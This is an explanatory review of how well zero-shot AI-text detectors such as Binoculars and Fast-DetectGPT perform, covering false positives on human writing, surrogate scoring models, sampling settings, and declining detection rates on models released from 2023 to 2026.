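Binoculars wrongly flagged three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues scored: the US Constitution, the *Cosmos* excerpt and Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. They argue that this is consistent with what the detector measures, because a language model could well produce a text it has memorised. They add that flagging such texts may be useful when looking for plagiarism, but harmful when removing machine text from training data. Eleven hand-picked texts are not enough to estimate the FPR for memorised writing in general.

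*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* independently tested detectors on reviews of scientific papers. The human reviews dated from 2017 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers set each zero-shot detector's threshold so that it flagged none of the human reviews in a calibration set, then applied it to other human reviews. Binoculars had a false positive rate of 0.0%, to one decimal place, and Fast-DetectGPT had 0.2%. Fast-DetectGPT's result shows that a threshold with no false positives in one sample can produce some in another.

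At the threshold that gave this low FPR, Binoculars caught only 51% of the reviews that GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B wrote from a basic prompt, while Fast-DetectGPT caught all of them. Among human reviews that a language model had polished for grammar and clarity, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 3.5% to 4.6%, depending on the set, and Binoculars flagged at most 0.1%. These are false positives only if the conference allows such polishing. The NeurIPS conference received over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If people had written all of them without help, a detector with an FPR of 0.2% would have wrongly flagged about 150.

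## How much accuracy is lost on newer models and unknown sources?

Most of the high AUROC values for DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT come from white-box tests. Anyone checking a text of unknown origin has to use a surrogate, which may be years older than the model that wrote it. In the original 2023 tests, using a surrogate lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC by a few hundredths. At a false positive rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars miss almost all scientific abstracts rewritten by models from 2025 and 2026.

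### Surrogates in the original tests

The DetectGPT paper tests all nine pairings of source and scoring model among GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-J. Detection was most accurate when a model scored its own text. The choice of scoring model also mattered, but larger models were not reliably better. GPT-J, the largest of the three, was the weakest scorer on average.

Fast-DetectGPT's developers ran a larger comparison with GPT-Neo-2.7B as the surrogate. The table gives average AUROC, with log-probability alone as a baseline.

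| Source of the machine text | Scoring model | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | the source model | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Five open models | GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.87 | 0.97 | – |
| ChatGPT | GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The loss is larger than the second row shows, because GPT-Neo-2.7B is one of the five open models, so it scored its own text in a fifth of the tests. Without those tests, DetectGPT falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and Fast-DetectGPT from 0.99 to 0.96.

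On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, DetectGPT's 100 rewrites per text made it slower and less accurate than plain log-probability from the same surrogate model. Its AUROC on GPT-4's news articles was 0.57, close to chance. Fast-DetectGPT was much more accurate, but its AUROC on GPT-4 text ranged from 0.96 on stories to 0.85 on answers to biomedical questions. Even on stories, it wrongly flagged nearly 10% of human-written texts when set to catch 89% of GPT-4's.

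### Two results for Binoculars on GPT-4

In practice, Binoculars always uses a surrogate for the model that wrote the text, since few people want to detect text by Falcon-7B. For GPT-4's texts, Hans and colleagues report a detection rate of 89.57% in the main paper and 42% (54 of 129) in an appendix.

Both tests used Open Orca, a public collection of instructions with answers from GPT-3 and GPT-4. For the main result, Hans and colleagues scored the existing GPT-4 answers. For the appendix, they had the March 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro write new answers to randomly chosen instructions from the collection. Binoculars detected 125 of Gemini's 129 texts, so Open Orca instructions do not always produce text that is hard to detect.

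Chance does not explain the gap either, because with 129 texts the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from about 34% to 50%. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 between the two tests, or the new answers may have differed in length or sampling settings. Hans and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the appendix does not state which threshold they used. The lower figure is more relevant to someone checking new text, because it comes from GPT-4 as it was when they ran the test.

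### Sampling settings and unfamiliar models

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on text from 11 models in eight kinds of writing, with each detector's threshold set to give a false positive rate of 5%. Binoculars caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts and Fast-DetectGPT caught 96.1%. On GPT-4's texts, Binoculars caught 91.9% and Fast-DetectGPT 73.9%. Both detectors did much worse on models without chat training. For example, Binoculars caught 91.7% of texts by the chat version of Mistral-7B but 62.3% of those by the base version. This fits the idea that chat training makes text more predictable.

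The largest losses came from a repetition penalty, a setting that lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. It pushes the model towards less likely words, which makes the text more surprising. Across the detectors, the penalty lowered the detection rate by up to 38 percentage points. On news articles, Binoculars caught every GPT-4 text written with greedy decoding but only 0.1% of Mistral texts written with random sampling and the penalty. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rates ranged from 100% to 0%. A detection rate for a named model therefore means little without the sampling settings.

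Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, chose models and datasets that the detectors' developers had not used. They tested seven detectors, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, on text from GPT-4o and three small open models. In some settings, the TPR at an FPR of 1% was as low as 0%. This is the lowest result from any of the seven detectors, some of which are trained, so it is not typical of either zero-shot method.

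### Binoculars on models from 2023 to 2025

David tested Binoculars on eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model wrote scientific text from a title and stories from a Reddit prompt. OpenAI's models also wrote news articles from a one-sentence summary. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%, with AUROC in brackets where David reports it.

| Source model | Release | Academic | News | Stories |
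|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 62% (0.99) | 41% (0.99) | 99% (0.99) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% (0.88) | 1% (0.97) | 40% (0.98) |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0% (0.93) | 9% (0.85) | 27% (0.91) |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0% (0.80) | 11% (0.95) | 30% (0.97) |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 49% | – | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 11% | – | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5% | – | 62% |
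| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | 6% | – | 81% |

On academic text, Binoculars detected none of the output of the three newer OpenAI models, although its AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.93. A few very machine-like human texts are enough to cause this mismatch.

Detection rates do not fall steadily with each release. On academic text, most of the drop came between the first and second model from each company. On stories, Binoculars caught more of Claude 4 Sonnet's texts than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and a detection rate of 81% would still be useful for some purposes. The kind of writing affects detection at least as much as the model's age does.

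Even for GPT-3.5, David found a TPR of only 41%, while Hans and colleagues originally reported 100% on ChatGPT's news articles at the same FPR. The two tests used different articles and prompts, and David's texts were shorter, at no more than 256 tokens. Text length may explain part of the gap, since Binoculars does better on longer texts.

Some of David's percentages are rough. For GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the Claude models, he started with at most 400 human texts of each kind and set some aside to choose thresholds, so an FPR of 1% means that four or fewer human texts were wrongly flagged as AI. The GPT-4o results use about five times as much data and show the same collapse on academic text.

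### Rewritten abstracts, 2023 to 2026

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports the most recent large test. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in *PNAS*, a multidisciplinary science journal. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released the models between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model reduced an abstract to bullet points, then expanded them into a new abstract.

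Nakajima and Mizuno ran Binoculars with its default Falcon pair and Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo-2.7B as both the sampling and scoring model. They set each threshold for a 1% FPR on 5,000 other human abstracts, which makes it much more reliable than thresholds based on the few hundred human texts in most earlier tests. They then scored 3,955 rewrites from each version.

The median TPR across the 23 versions was 4.3% for Fast-DetectGPT and 2.5% for Binoculars. Flagging texts at random would give 1%. The strict threshold only partly explains these low rates, since the median AUROC was also low, at 0.65 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.67 for Binoculars. The table shows the TPR for ten of the versions in order of release.

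| Source model | Release | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 19.8% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o (third version) | November 2024 | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 20.2% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
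| Qwen3.8 | August 2026 | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer | August 2026 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Each detector caught less than a third of the rewrites by every model version. GPT-4, the oldest model in the test, was as hard to detect as GPT-5. For OpenAI's models, detection improved slightly up to the end of 2024, then fell to almost nothing with GPT-5.

The newer models are nevertheless harder to detect as a group. Among the 11 versions before GPT-5, the median TPR was 8.5% for Fast-DetectGPT and 9.4% for Binoculars. Among the 12 versions from GPT-5 onwards, the medians were 2.6% and 0.7%, and for nine of those 12, Binoculars did no better than random flagging. The later group contains more OpenAI models, which were hard to detect in both periods, but detection rates also fell similarly for Alibaba's Qwen models. Binoculars caught 26.5% of rewrites by Qwen2.5 and at most 3.4% of those by any of the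 three Qwen models from 2026.

### Why do the detectors miss so much?

Newer models' text still differs from human text in ways that a program can learn, but the old scoring models' probabilities no longer capture much of the difference. At an FPR of 1%, a classifier that David trained on each model's output caught 99% to 100% of the same kind of academic text on which Binoculars' performance collapsed. Nakajima and Mizuno's classifiers, trained on rewrites by the version under test, had a median TPR of 99.9%. David suggests that Binoculars' performance collapsed because newer models write more like people, but his classifier results count against a simple version of that explanation.

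The age of the scoring models may therefore be the problem. Hans and colleagues speculate that Binoculars works on other models' text because modern language models have nearly identical components and train largely on web pages from similar periods. If so, Falcon-7B, from 2023, should become a worse surrogate as newer models use different data and training methods. David similarly suggests that Binoculars did well on GPT-3.5's stories because GPT-3.5 resembles the Falcon models.

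A direct test would score the same texts with old and new scoring models and compare the results at a fixed FPR. Nakajima and Mizuno used only the old scoring models. David writes that he also ran Binoculars with pairs from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but he does not compare the pairs in his results. So neither study can separate the effect of changes in how models write from the effect of an outdated detector.

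The effect of genre is better established. David held the source model and the detector fixed, and Binoculars' TPR on GPT-4o text ranged from 0% for academic writing to 40% for stories. Formal scientific prose follows strong conventions, so human authors may be nearly as predictable as a model. The scoring models may also have memorised many published abstracts. Neither study tested these explanations. The near-zero rates do not extend to all academic writing, since Fast-DetectGPT caught every peer review that GPT-4o wrote from a basic prompt.

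Rewriting is unlikely to be the main reason for the low rates on abstracts, though it might also make detection harder because the new text keeps the content and some of the wording of a human original. GPT-4o wrote David's academic texts from titles alone, and Binoculars caught none of them. In the *PNAS* test, it caught 5% to 9% of the rewrites by the three GPT-4o versions. The two studies used different abstracts and thresholds, so this comparison is only approximate.

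Nakajima and Mizuno varied the amount of rewriting, but only for their trained classifiers. Lighter editing was harder to detect, even for classifiers trained on that kind of text. On a smaller set of 500 abstracts, the median TPR was 97% when language models worked from bullet points and 76% when they were asked only to improve clarity and coherence. Paraphrasing machine text can lower detection rates further.

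### Better surrogates

If old surrogates are the problem, a detector could use a scoring model closer to the source. *Glimpse* applies this idea to proprietary models. Fast-DetectGPT needs the whole probability distribution at each position, but the interfaces of these models may return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Glimpse estimates the rest from those. With GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, Fast-DetectGPT reached an average AUROC of about 0.95 on text from five models that were recent in 2024.

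That AUROC indicates good ranking, but David's results show that it guarantees little about how much AI text a detector catches at an FPR of 1%. The method also depends on companies offering an interface that scores user-supplied text. If they withdraw it, the detector must go back to an open surrogate.

Newer open models, such as the Llama-3-8B pair that the Fast-DetectGPT project now proposes, are easier to use, but changing the scoring pair can make a detector worse. Hans and colleagues found that a Llama-based pair slightly outperformed Falcon on news, stories and essays written by ChatGPT. But on another of their datasets, a pair built on Llama-2-13B detected only 0.3% of machine texts at an FPR of 0.01%, despite an AUROC of 0.997. A new pair therefore needs its own threshold and testing on the kind of writing it will classify.

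### Trained detectors

Trained detectors do far better on models they were trained on, but they can fail just as badly on a new one. David's classifier, trained on GPT-3.5, caught 97% of that model's texts but only 22% of o4-mini's. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained classifiers only on a company's earlier versions, the TPR was above 85% for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer. Pangram, a commercial trained detector, wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 80% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

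The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on passages of about 500 words by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each detector missed at most 1% of the texts written from a basic prompt. When the models imitated a particular author after reading five samples, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the texts, and 24% to 29% on scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 4%. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies within a text, so word probabilities can still help identify text from 2026 models.
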